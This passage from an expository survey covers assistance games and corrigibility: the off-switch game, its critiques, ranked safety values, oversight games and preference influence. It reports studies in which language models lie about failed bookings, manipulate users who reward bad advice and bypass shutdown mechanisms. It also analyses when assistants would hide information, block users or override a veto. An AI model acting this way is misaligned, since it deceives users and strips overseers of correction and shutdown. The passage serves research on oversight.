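| Those the person starts with | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
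| Those the person would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| Those of each moment, with any influence forbidden | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Those of each moment, counting only the next step | Can still reward influence, and makes the assistant less capable |
| One set that the designers judge to be correct | Designers have to choose it, and serving it can lead the person away from it |
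| All that the person could come to have, none of which may be worse served than by doing nothing | Allows only inaction in Bob's case |

Serving a person's starting preferences can leave them worse off, even though it sounds safest. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life (−10 per step), but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

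Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that people would welcome. For example, the conspiracy theories could be piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, a rule that prevents Bob from being converted to conspiracy theories would also prevent him from being led to love the piano.

These examples are tiny, and they assume that the system knows every preference and how it will change. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. For a narrow task such as a booking, the user's starting preferences are probably a good enough guide, though even then a user may be glad to change plans after hearing about a storm.

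Shortening the assistant's horizon is only a partial remedy. Influencing a person often lowers the assistant's reward at first and raises it at every later step, so it is worthwhile only if the assistant counts enough steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for problems with two possible sets of preferences, where a change can't be reversed. If the change would raise the person's average ratings in the long run, an assistant that maximises those ratings will cause it once its horizon is long enough. A shorter horizon removes such incentives, but it also hides delayed harm. Clickbait raises engagement now but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that would choose it when looking one step ahead avoids it when looking further. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

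### Changing what the person sees

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistants that share the person's true reward in a world that neither of them sees completely. An action *interferes with observations* if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if deleting or scrambling parts of the first could produce the second, but not the reverse.

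An assistant that shares the person's true reward often does best by being open. Suppose an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

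An assistant provably never needs to interfere with what a person sees if the person plays optimally and the assistant sees nothing the person doesn't. If either condition fails, hiding things can help the person in three ways.

The assistant may know something it can't say. For example, someone asks for a list of available software versions without knowing which ones work with their other programs. The assistant knows, but can only remove entries from the list. If one of four versions is compatible, a person choosing at random from the full list will pick it a quarter of the time, but will always pick it if the assistant removes the other three.

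This is consistent with the proof that free information can't lower the expected result, because the omissions are themselves informative. A person who knows the assistant's rule can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies never interferes if we judge the assistant's whole policy in this way instead of each action alone. An assistant that can send messages freely can also share what it knows without hiding anything, although messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

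An assistant can also hide information to learn what the person prefers. In another example, a person picks one of two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors, and slightly about who made its main processor. Neither available machine is built for graphics processors, so if the assistant described both accurately, the person's choice would reveal only the slight preference. Instead, the assistant makes one look as if it were built for them, watches which machine the person picks, and uses what it learns to schedule a later job. The person sees false information now but gets a better machine later. The assistant would have no incentive to do this if the person could tell it their preferences. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be cumbersome, but the game treats preferences as fixed, so the assistant would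 need to ask only once.

The third reason is human error. Emmons and colleagues use a common model in which a person picks the better of two options with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the difference in expected value and β measures how reliable the person is. Suppose one of two command settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual reveals which is better and by how much, while a short summary reveals only which is better, so the person values it at 4. With β = 1, the summary leads to an average of 4 × 0.982 = 3.93. The manual leads to ½ × (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999) = 3.86, because the simulated person gets careless on learning that little is at stake. With β = 0.1, however, the same formula gives 2.39 for the summary and 2.60 for the manual. An assistant that withholds information for someone's own good therefore needs to know how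 that person makes mistakes.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each was worth the sum of two random numbers. The person saw the first number for every product, the assistant saw the second for some of them, and the assistant could hide products from the person. When the assistant had no information of its own, each hidden product lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more hiding products helped, up to a point. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, so the assistant made the choice.

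A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities from what they see, though with more uncertainty. Emmons and colleagues therefore use the term "interference" rather than "deception". Real users seldom know the policy, and the researchers suggest telling them when an assistant has hidden something and letting them override it.

### Narrowing what the person can do

An assistant can also take away a person's choices by blocking what they try to do. In the Minecraft experiment, some PPO assistants earned reward only for their own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this "could be dangerous", because such an assistant may earn more reward by preventing the person from acting and then doing the work itself.

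Suppose ten blocks are left to place, and the person and the assistant would place five each. Under the shared reward, a correct block counts 1 no matter who places it, so the total is 10 with or without the person, and blocking them only delays it. If the assistant counts only its own blocks, it earns 5 by working alongside the person and 10 by blocking them and placing every block itself. Laidlaw and colleagues raise such blocking as a possibility but don't report that any assistant did it. AssistanceZero used the shared reward.

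The shared reward doesn't remove the incentive completely. Each wrong block the person places subtracts 1, so an assistant that expects the person to place more wrong blocks than right ones would gain by stopping them. An overconfident assistant with the wrong idea of the house might expect this even when the person is right. It could then block the corrections that would have exposed its error.

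### Reactive assistants that learn to win approval

Single-turn training gives an assistant less reason to steer the person, because nothing that happens after the rating affects its score. But a reply can still influence the rating itself, because a person gives it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns.

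In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to mislead the user by claiming that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not yet tried, or to change what the user wanted by casting doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

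In another task, users described a temptation such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving the rest proper advice. After this training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often reduced the harm, but in the booking task it replaced lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of the trip.

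The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so these results provide little evidence of how often real users would reward it. But they do show that manipulation doesn't require a long horizon. It is still unclear whether a long horizon makes it worse. Williams and colleagues also trained over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, and they suspect their method was too weak.

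Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the true reward and not on feedback. The false booking claim would therefore not raise the score, since the user still has no ticket. In their proposal for language assistants, though, the protection depends on how well a language model judges success, and it doesn't cover an assistant that changes what the user wants.

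### Aiming at the person's ability to act

Some researchers would rather have the assistant increase a person's empowerment than pursue a guess about their goal. Du and colleagues define the empowerment of a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s),

where A is a sequence of the person's actions, S_T is the state they end up in after T steps, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If actions have predictable results, E is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Opening a door that raises this number from four to eight adds one bit, while a second door to the same room adds nothing.

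They tested the idea with a simulated person shut in by four heavy blocks at the centre of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. Each row covers 100 trials.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
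| Infers the goal from all spaces on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and both were stuck. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block, but the person took almost twice as many steps with it as with correct goal inference.

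Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with an assistant that couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers approximated it with the spread of positions the craft reached under random controls. People landed successfully 33% of the time with an assistant trained partly for empowerment and 17% of the time with one trained without it. Participants also found the task easier with the first assistant. They felt more in control on average, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of survey questions.

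In the same study, when training gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered. A hovering craft has more options than a landed one, so the assistant kept the pilot's options open by preventing the landing the pilot wanted.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tries to count only the options that matter to the person. Its measure, *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information between the person's current action and future states, given how the person actually behaves instead of how they could behave. The assistant maximises its discounted sum over time. In simulations, this worked better than Du and colleagues' method on harder versions of the block task and extended to a cooperative cooking game.

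The paper also proves that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the person's average reward. The proof assumes a long horizon, a person who makes better choices more often than worse ones, a world in which every state is reachable, and goals spread evenly over all possible states. Real goals are not spread evenly, and a good average across goals does not guarantee a good result for a user with an unusual goal.

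Another weakness of the definition is that mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty in the action. Someone who knows exactly what they want and always does the same thing in a given state therefore scores zero there, however much that action achieves. An assistant that maximised only this measure could have a reason to lead a decisive user into situations where they waver.

Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal works better than empowerment when the possible goals are few and known, and they propose combining the two methods. A combined assistant could fall back on empowerment when it is unsure of the goal. It would still serve only its own user, and giving that user more options may harm other people, a problem discussed in *Where assistance fits in cooperative AI*.

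## When a planning assistant leaves the decision to people

An assistant that has misjudged a person, or has begun to influence them, does less harm if the person can still stop it. But a planning assistant compares the futures that could follow from each option, including letting the person stop it, and will leave the decision to them only if that option scores higher than going ahead. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) worked out when this happens in *The Off-Switch Game*.

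In the game, an assistant considers one action, which is worth U to the person. U may be negative, and the assistant has only a belief about it. It can do one of three things:

- act at once, which brings E[U] on average;
- switch itself off, which brings 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the assistant off.

A person who knows U and never errs will allow the action if U is above 0 and veto it otherwise. Waiting then brings E[max(U, 0)], and the gain over the better of the other two options is

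E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This gain is a value of information, because the person's response shows the assistant whether acting or doing nothing is better. Free information can't lower the expected result, and this response raises it unless the assistant is already sure whether the action would help or harm.

In the original Portland booking, U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Booking Oregon at once is worth 2. Proposing it to a user who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This gain of 4 over booking at once is half the gain from asking about the city, because a veto prevents the wrong booking but doesn't lead to the right one.

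If the assistant's confidence is p and the interruption lowers the payoff by 1, waiting is worth 10p − 1 and booking at once is worth 20p − 10, so the assistant waits only if p is below 0.9. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove more generally that when communication lowers the payoff, an assistant that is certain of the person's preferences never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. They conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't treat messages to the assistant as lowering the payoff.

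### People who approve or veto by mistake

Suppose interruptions are free again, but the user vetoes a correct booking, or approves a wrong one, with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

p(1 − ε) × 10 + (1 − p)ε × (−10) = 10(p − ε).

Waiting beats booking at once when ε is below 1 − p, so the assistant waits only if the user errs less often than it expects to err itself. At a confidence of 0.6, it waits if the user's error rate is below 0.4. At 0.99, the limit falls to 0.01, so the assistant books without waiting for a user who misreads one confirmation in fifty. Higher stakes raise the limit. If a wrong ticket cost the user 100 instead of 10, the assistant with a confidence of 0.99 would wait for anyone who erred less than about 9% of the time.

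Benavoli and colleagues use a model in which people err more often when the options are close in value. Suppose the assistant believes that its action beats doing nothing by an amount with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the person judges that amount with a random error of standard deviation n. If both are normally distributed, deferring is worth

μΦ(μ/S) + (s²/S)φ(μ/S), where S = √(s² + n²).

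Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With μ and n both equal to 1, acting is worth 1. Deferring is worth 1.32 if s is 2, but only 0.87 if s is 0.5. As s approaches zero, the second term vanishes and deferring can't be the best option. When people make mistakes, an assistant must be uncertain to defer to them, but uncertainty isn't always enough. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with such people. An assistant that kept only a best estimate of their preferences never deferred, but versions that tracked their own uncertainty did.

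### Four premises and their critics

These results suggest that designers could keep a planning assistant under control by keeping it uncertain about what the person wants. Such an assistant has no reason to disable its off switch, provided that the person judges well enough, the assistant's model includes what the person really wants, neither side has information the other lacks, and the uncertainty lasts. Each of these premises has drawn an objection.

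#### The person judges well enough

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, show that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows each order literally. Obedience therefore has a price. Suppose the assistant is rightly 99% sure that the user wants Oregon, the user errs 5% of the time, and the user vetoes Oregon. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Oregon is now

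0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84.

The assistant concludes that the veto was probably a slip, and expects 6.8 from booking Oregon anyway. It can't do so in the off-switch game, where the veto is final. Outside the game, an assistant with this belief would have a reason to get around the veto.

Milli and colleagues suggest a middle ground, in which robots decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience. How strongly an assistant should favor obedience depends on how often its confidence is misplaced. The table compares two assistants when the user errs 5% of the time and each interruption carries a penalty of 1.

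| Assistant | Confidence 0.6, correct | Confidence 0.99, correct | Confidence 0.99, but right only 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits only if its own estimate favours waiting | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2 |
| Always waits for approval | 4.5 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

Among bookings with a stated confidence of 0.99, always waiting loses 1.4 when the confidence is justified and gains 2.5 when it isn't. Always waiting is therefore better only if the confidence is unjustified in more than about 36% of these bookings. If the penalty for a wrong ticket were 100, that threshold would fall to about 1.5%, so the case for obedience is much stronger for actions that could do serious damage.

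#### The assistant's model contains the truth

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that errors in the set of reward functions an assistant considers can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) For example, every goal considered possible by the assistant that was about to book Wednesday, for a user whose friend is away until Friday, makes this a good booking. The assistant can predict that it would have to treat a veto as a slip. It calculates that waiting is worth 10(1 − ε) and booking is worth 10, so it books without waiting, and the user loses the veto when they need it.

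If the assistant reserved some probability for goals not on its list, it could treat a veto as evidence for one of them, but only if it had a sensible estimate of how people with such goals behave. Carey instead argues for systems whose response to a shutdown command depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

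#### Neither side holds private information

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) show that an assistant may avoid shutdown even when it shares the interests of a perfectly rational person and both play optimally. This can happen when each knows something the other doesn't.

Suppose the assistant can see whether a fare is a bargain, worth 10, or ordinary, worth 1. Only the user knows whether the dates suit them, which adds 3, or clash with other plans, which subtracts 3. All four combinations are equally likely, and the assistant can say nothing beyond proposing a booking. If it proposes every fare, the user should approve every one, since a fare is worth 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 on average even when the dates clash. The average result is 5.5. If the assistant books bargains at once and proposes only ordinary fares, the user can infer that a proposed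 fare is ordinary and veto it if the dates clash. The average result is then

½ × 10 + ½ × (½ × 4 + ½ × 0) = 6.

The assistant serves the user better by bypassing them half the time.

If the assistant could say which kind of fare it had found, proposing every fare would also bring 6. Better communication could therefore help, but partial improvements can backfire. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can weaken the assistant's incentive to wait. This can happen because a proposal conveys information, and its meaning depends on what each side knows.

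#### The uncertainty lasts

If the user never errs and interrupting them has no downside, the gain from waiting is 10(1 − p) for any confidence p above 0.5. It falls from 4 at 0.6 to 0.1 at 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.999. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the end of this process the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an assistant has learned all it can from people, it gains no information from their approval, so it acts on its best remaining estimate, even if it is still uncertain. Uncertainty favours waiting only if the person's decision would resolve some of it, and a user who has no idea whether they would enjoy Oregon can't resolve the assistant's uncertainty about that. Even an assistant with more to learn may choose to learn by watching people while it keeps running, since being switched off would end its work.

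The common claim that acting without approval is harmless holds if the assistant's model is sound. An assistant that is correctly 99.9% sure makes one wrong booking in a thousand, and asking each time would only be a nuisance. But the assistant that knew nothing about Friday was also certain, and its calculations looked no different from those of an assistant that was right.

Another reply is that preferences change, so old evidence becomes less reliable and some uncertainty always returns. The off-switch game leaves this out because U is fixed throughout. An assistant designed for changing preferences might stay uncertain for longer, but it would also face the incentives, described in the previous section, to influence people.

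### Ranked safety values

Some designs give the assistant a reason to defer that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the person. Nayebi starts from a definition by Soares and others (2015), in which a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't cause them to press it, and ensures that any agents it creates behave the same way. Otherwise, it pursues its task.

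Nayebi's assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. In order of weight, they reward:

1. waiting for approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. preserving other options, as in Turner's attainable utility preservation;
5. doing the task.

The weights α₁ to α₅ must be far enough apart that a lower score can't outweigh a higher one. For deference, the condition is

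α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

where B is the most that the task can gain or lose. If B is 10 and the weights on truthfulness, low impact and the task are 42, 41 and 1, the weight on deference must exceed 72.5.

Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal policy then waits for approval whenever it can, no matter how uncertain the assistant is, how careless the person is, or what either of them knows. The proof is short because the first score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off, which largely builds the result into the scores. In the Portland example, the assistant asks for approval whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.99, and the loss from asking is the difference between the two rows of the table above.

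A person's approval doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi shows that an assistant can meet the single-round requirements and still leave the person worse off on average, for example because the person approves harmful actions. To rule this out, the person has to veto every action that looks worse than shutdown given what they know, and shutdown itself must not be harmful on average.

Nayebi also extends the guarantee to tasks with many steps, in which the assistant has learned its scores imperfectly. The extension requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the four safety weights and Bα₅. The smallest margin is less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because it includes α₄ and three larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that a reward two steps away counts for little more than 1% of its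 value at most. Such an assistant is almost myopic, so the theorem doesn't cover one that plans far ahead.

### A shutdown command that outranks the task

Benavoli and colleagues treat ordinary deference and obedience to a shutdown command as separate problems. For ordinary deference, they still rely on uncertainty but drop the assumption that people can rank all their options. Someone who cares about both time and money may be unable to rank a fast, expensive flight against a slow, cheap one. If an annotation form forces them to choose, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes a complete ranking will interpret this inconsistency as carelessness and so have less reason to defer.

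Benavoli and colleagues therefore let people say that two options are incomparable, and have the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that no other option is then better than deferring to a person who makes no real mistakes. But if the person does make mistakes and the assistant has no uncertainty, deferring is still the worse choice. Allowing incomplete preferences thus removes one false reason for distrusting people, but the assistant still needs uncertainty. The assistant also becomes less decisive, because it takes no action when its options are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues expect it to defer more often as well, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one.

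Their solution for shutdown commands doesn't need uncertainty. It responds to a result by Thornley, which they also derive in their own framework. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will therefore try either to prevent people from pressing it or to get it pressed.

One remedy is a bonus for doing whatever the person has commanded, whether that is to shut down or to continue. A finite bonus can fail on a long job. If obeying a shutdown command earns 100 and each booking is worth 10, an assistant with eleven bookings left gains 110 by ignoring the command. An infinite bonus would make all differences between tasks irrelevant. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a *lexicographic* order, in which the assistant ranks options by obedience and considers the task only to break ties. They prove that it then never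 blocks a shutdown that the person has ordered and never causes one that the person hasn't. They recommend building this order in rather than having the assistant learn it from examples, because if the examples don't record what the person had commanded, the assistant will learn to prefer always shutting down or always staying on.

This protection doesn't reduce the assistant's value until someone gives the shutdown command. At a confidence of 0.99, the assistant can book at once and provide the full value of 9.8. But the rule only makes the assistant stop when told, so the user may find out about the wrong ticket after the purchase. A mistaken shutdown command also ends the task, however valuable it is.

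The proof takes the user's command as given, but a planning assistant might be able to influence it, for example by hiding an error that would otherwise lead the user to shut it down. The assistant earns the same top-level score for obeying whichever command it receives, so that score gives it no reason to leave the user's choice alone, and the task may give it a reason to interfere. Nayebi's separate scores for truthfulness and access to the switch are meant to address this kind of behaviour.

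### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) try to limit approval to where it matters. They leave a trained assistant unchanged and add a layer that decides at each step whether to act or ask. At the same time, the person decides whether to trust the assistant or oversee it. The person can correct or stop an action only if the assistant asks and the person oversees, so the person's control depends on whether the assistant asks. The game involves no uncertainty about preferences. In the main version, both sides share a reward with a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

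Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the person can't lose when the assistant gains by acting instead of asking. The game must be a *potential game*, in which a single shared function tracks how each side's result changes when that side alone changes its policy, and the person must get no separate benefit from being asked. With a fully shared reward, the result is immediate because both sides have the same score. If each side's reward also has a private part of up to κ per step, the person may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). For κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 that is 40, so even small differences in interests can matter when the assistant has a long horizon.

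They also prove that if the two sides can avoid all unsafe actions, some pair of policies does so with the least oversight, and neither side can reduce the oversight further on its own without giving up safety. But the two sides may not find that pair. Take one decision with a 10% chance of an unsafe action, a penalty of 50, and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, the expected shared rewards are:

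| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Assistant asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

The outcome is by far the best when the assistant asks and the person oversees. But if the person always trusts the assistant, asking only makes the outcome worse, and if the assistant never asks, overseeing only makes it worse too. It is therefore also stable for the assistant to act without asking and the person to trust it. When each side learns separately, the theory guarantees that they reach a stable combination, but not necessarily the better one.

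In tests on tool-use tasks, the two sides did find the better one. The assistant asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. Language models played both roles, so the tests don't show whether people would learn to oversee at the right moments.

The loss of help is smaller than when the assistant waits every time. If each correction reduces the task's long-run value by at most ε, measured as if the original assistant took over again afterwards, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). However, someone has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe in each situation. Buying a ticket to the wrong Portland, for example, would count as unsafe only if someone had listed it.

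### Requests that work as warnings

The person and the assistant can also get stuck with acting and trusting because only the assistant can see the danger. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information on both sides to the same four choices. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. To the operator, this is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is damaged. The robot's sensors show a damaged bracket, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of damage at 30%. By that estimate the action is worth

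0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49,

so the operator would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and goes ahead with an action that it knows to be dangerous.

If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage, the request serves as a warning, and the operator stops the robot. The robot is only 50% sure that this operator would want to stop it, since another might put speed first, but the average gain over never asking is still 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Tong proves that under this shared understanding, the robot should ask whenever it thinks there is more than a 12% chance that the operator would want to stop, however likely the operator thought damage was beforehand. Without the shared understanding, asking has no effect unless the operator also puts the chance of damage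 above 34%. Avoidable harm therefore happens when the robot's estimate is above 12% but the operator's is not above 34%, and they lack the shared understanding.

Repetition can fix this. The operator may learn from accidents that the robot's proposals are often dangerous. Alternatively, the robot can ask every time it finds damage. In Tong's model, the operator ignores the first request but takes later ones seriously. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking every time beats never asking if the robot estimates more than a 13% chance that the operator wants to stop. Whether the operator learns from accidents or from repeated requests, at least one dangerous action gets through. The results assume that each side's private information has only two possible values, that the two sides' information is independent, and that the operator can only allow or stop the action.

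An assistant's request can serve as a warning only if the assistant doesn't ask about everything. Nayebi's assistant waits before every action, so its waiting can't serve as a warning. To warn people, it has to tell them what it has found, which Nayebi's model allows.

### Reactive assistants trained to defer

Autocomplete already leaves the decision to the user. It doesn't calculate the value of waiting for the user to decide, so growing confidence gives it no reason to stop waiting. A developer can train other reactive assistants to behave similarly, for example by rewarding them for asking before any purchase.

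None of the theorems above shows that such training will hold in new situations. It can also fail for the same reason as planning, because if training also rewards finished tasks, the stored policy may learn to avoid interruptions that lower its reward. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and others in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over user messages.

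A trained rule such as "ask before any purchase" also applies equally to a refundable bus ticket and an expensive flight. A narrower rule, such as asking only before non-refundable purchases, keeps most of the protection with fewer interruptions, but the developer has to choose the boundary before release. The developer can also enforce the rule outside the assistant by having the payment system reject any purchase the user hasn't confirmed. This works for both planning and reactive assistants, as long as there is no other way to pay. If there is another way, a planning assistant that counts confirmation as a delay has an incentive to look for it.

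## Where assistance fits in cooperative AI

Assistance is a special case of a wider problem. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, define *cooperative AI* as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They name four things that cooperation needs:

- **Understanding:** knowing the beliefs, incentives and capabilities of others.
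- **Communication:** building a shared language and overcoming mistrust and deception.
- **Commitment:** making promises that hold even when someone could gain by breaking them.
- **Institutions:** norms, rules and legal systems that support cooperation.

Agents' interests can be identical, partly in conflict or completely opposed. In an assistance game they are identical, which Dafoe and colleagues call an "edge case" among cooperation problems. They describe helping one person as "vertical" coordination because that person's preferences have priority. They consider "horizontal" coordination, among several people whose preferences all count, the core of cooperative AI.

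The assistance game includes the problems of understanding and communication, because only the person knows θ at the start. Both are easier than usual because the players share a reward, so neither can gain from a lie that harms the other. The shared reward also removes the problem of commitment, since neither player has a reason to break a promise that serves it. The players don't need institutions to settle conflicts of interest, but a norm about what each signal means would still help, and the definition of the game doesn't include one.

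Suppose the user can press one of two unlabelled buttons, X or Y, and the assistant then books a non-refundable ticket to one of the Portlands. If both take X to mean Oregon and Y to mean Maine, or both take them the other way round, the result is always 10. If instead the user always presses X, and the assistant would book Oregon whichever button was pressed, the result is 2 on average. Neither can improve this alone, because pressing Y for Maine achieves nothing while the assistant ignores it, and responding to Y achieves nothing while the user never presses it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the term *miscoordination* for failures to cooperate among agents with the same goal.

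### Learning a code over repeated play

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how well a person and an assistant can do if they start without a code and play many rounds. The person's preference θ may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. In each round:

1. The person sees θ and acts.
2. The assistant sees the person's action, but not θ, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees how large it is.

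The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one for the person and one for the assistant. For a share α between 0 and 1, the *assistance regret* after T rounds is

α · max over (πᴴ, πᴬ) of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ,

where rₜ is the reward the two actually received in round t, and πᴬ is the assistant's policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for both players whose regret grows more slowly than T when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. In the long run, the pair therefore earns at least about 63% of what the best joint policies would have earned. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and many games will go better.

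To see where the 63% comes from, suppose the assistant's response to each button is fixed. The person then presses the button with the most suitable response. The hard part is choosing a few responses that together serve many preferences. For example, imagine two buttons and six equally common kinds of trip. Package A suits trips 1 to 3, package B suits trips 4 to 6, and package C suits trips 2 to 5. A quick method that always adds the package suiting the most uncovered trips starts with C, which covers four, and then adds A or B, which covers only one more. Choosing A and B would cover all six.

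With k interchangeable buttons, the k best packages would together close the gap between the current total and the best one, so one of them must close at least 1/k of it. After k steps of the quick method, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, which is always below 1/e, or about 0.37. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need a more elaborate method because the person's actions can also affect the reward directly, but they reach the same bound.

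They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never gives a false "yes" and finds a true "yes" at least half the time. If RP equalled NP, such algorithms would exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt. The button problem shows why a larger share is hard to guarantee, because it includes *maximum coverage*, the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many items as possible. Guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible coverage is as hard as solving any problem in NP. This limit applies to choosing both policies together, whereas the person's policy was given in the PSPACE-hardness result for hidden goals.

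The person runs an algorithm that plans policies for both the person and the assistant, follows their own policy, and seldom changes the plan. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each action the person can take, and learns by trial and error which response to that action scores highest. The assistant is therefore reactive, since it maps actions directly to responses with no belief about θ, and the person does the planning. Real users are unlikely to follow such an algorithm, and they seldom give an accurate score after every response.

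Without a prior agreement, the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The shortfall shrinks faster if both players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of the person's actions into assistant policies, because the person can then spell out a new policy whenever the plan changes. With this code, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/2), so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The guaranteed share stays at 63%. Language gives users and chatbots something like this code from the start, which is a large advantage over buttons.

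The guarantee doesn't apply if θ depends on what happened in earlier rounds, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes what the person wants. Each round also ends after one response, which leaves out long tasks with a single goal.

### Planning for the wrong partner

An assistant can also fail to coordinate because its partner doesn't act as it expects. In a contest between two players, one player's mistake usually helps the other. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects a reward of 3 but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

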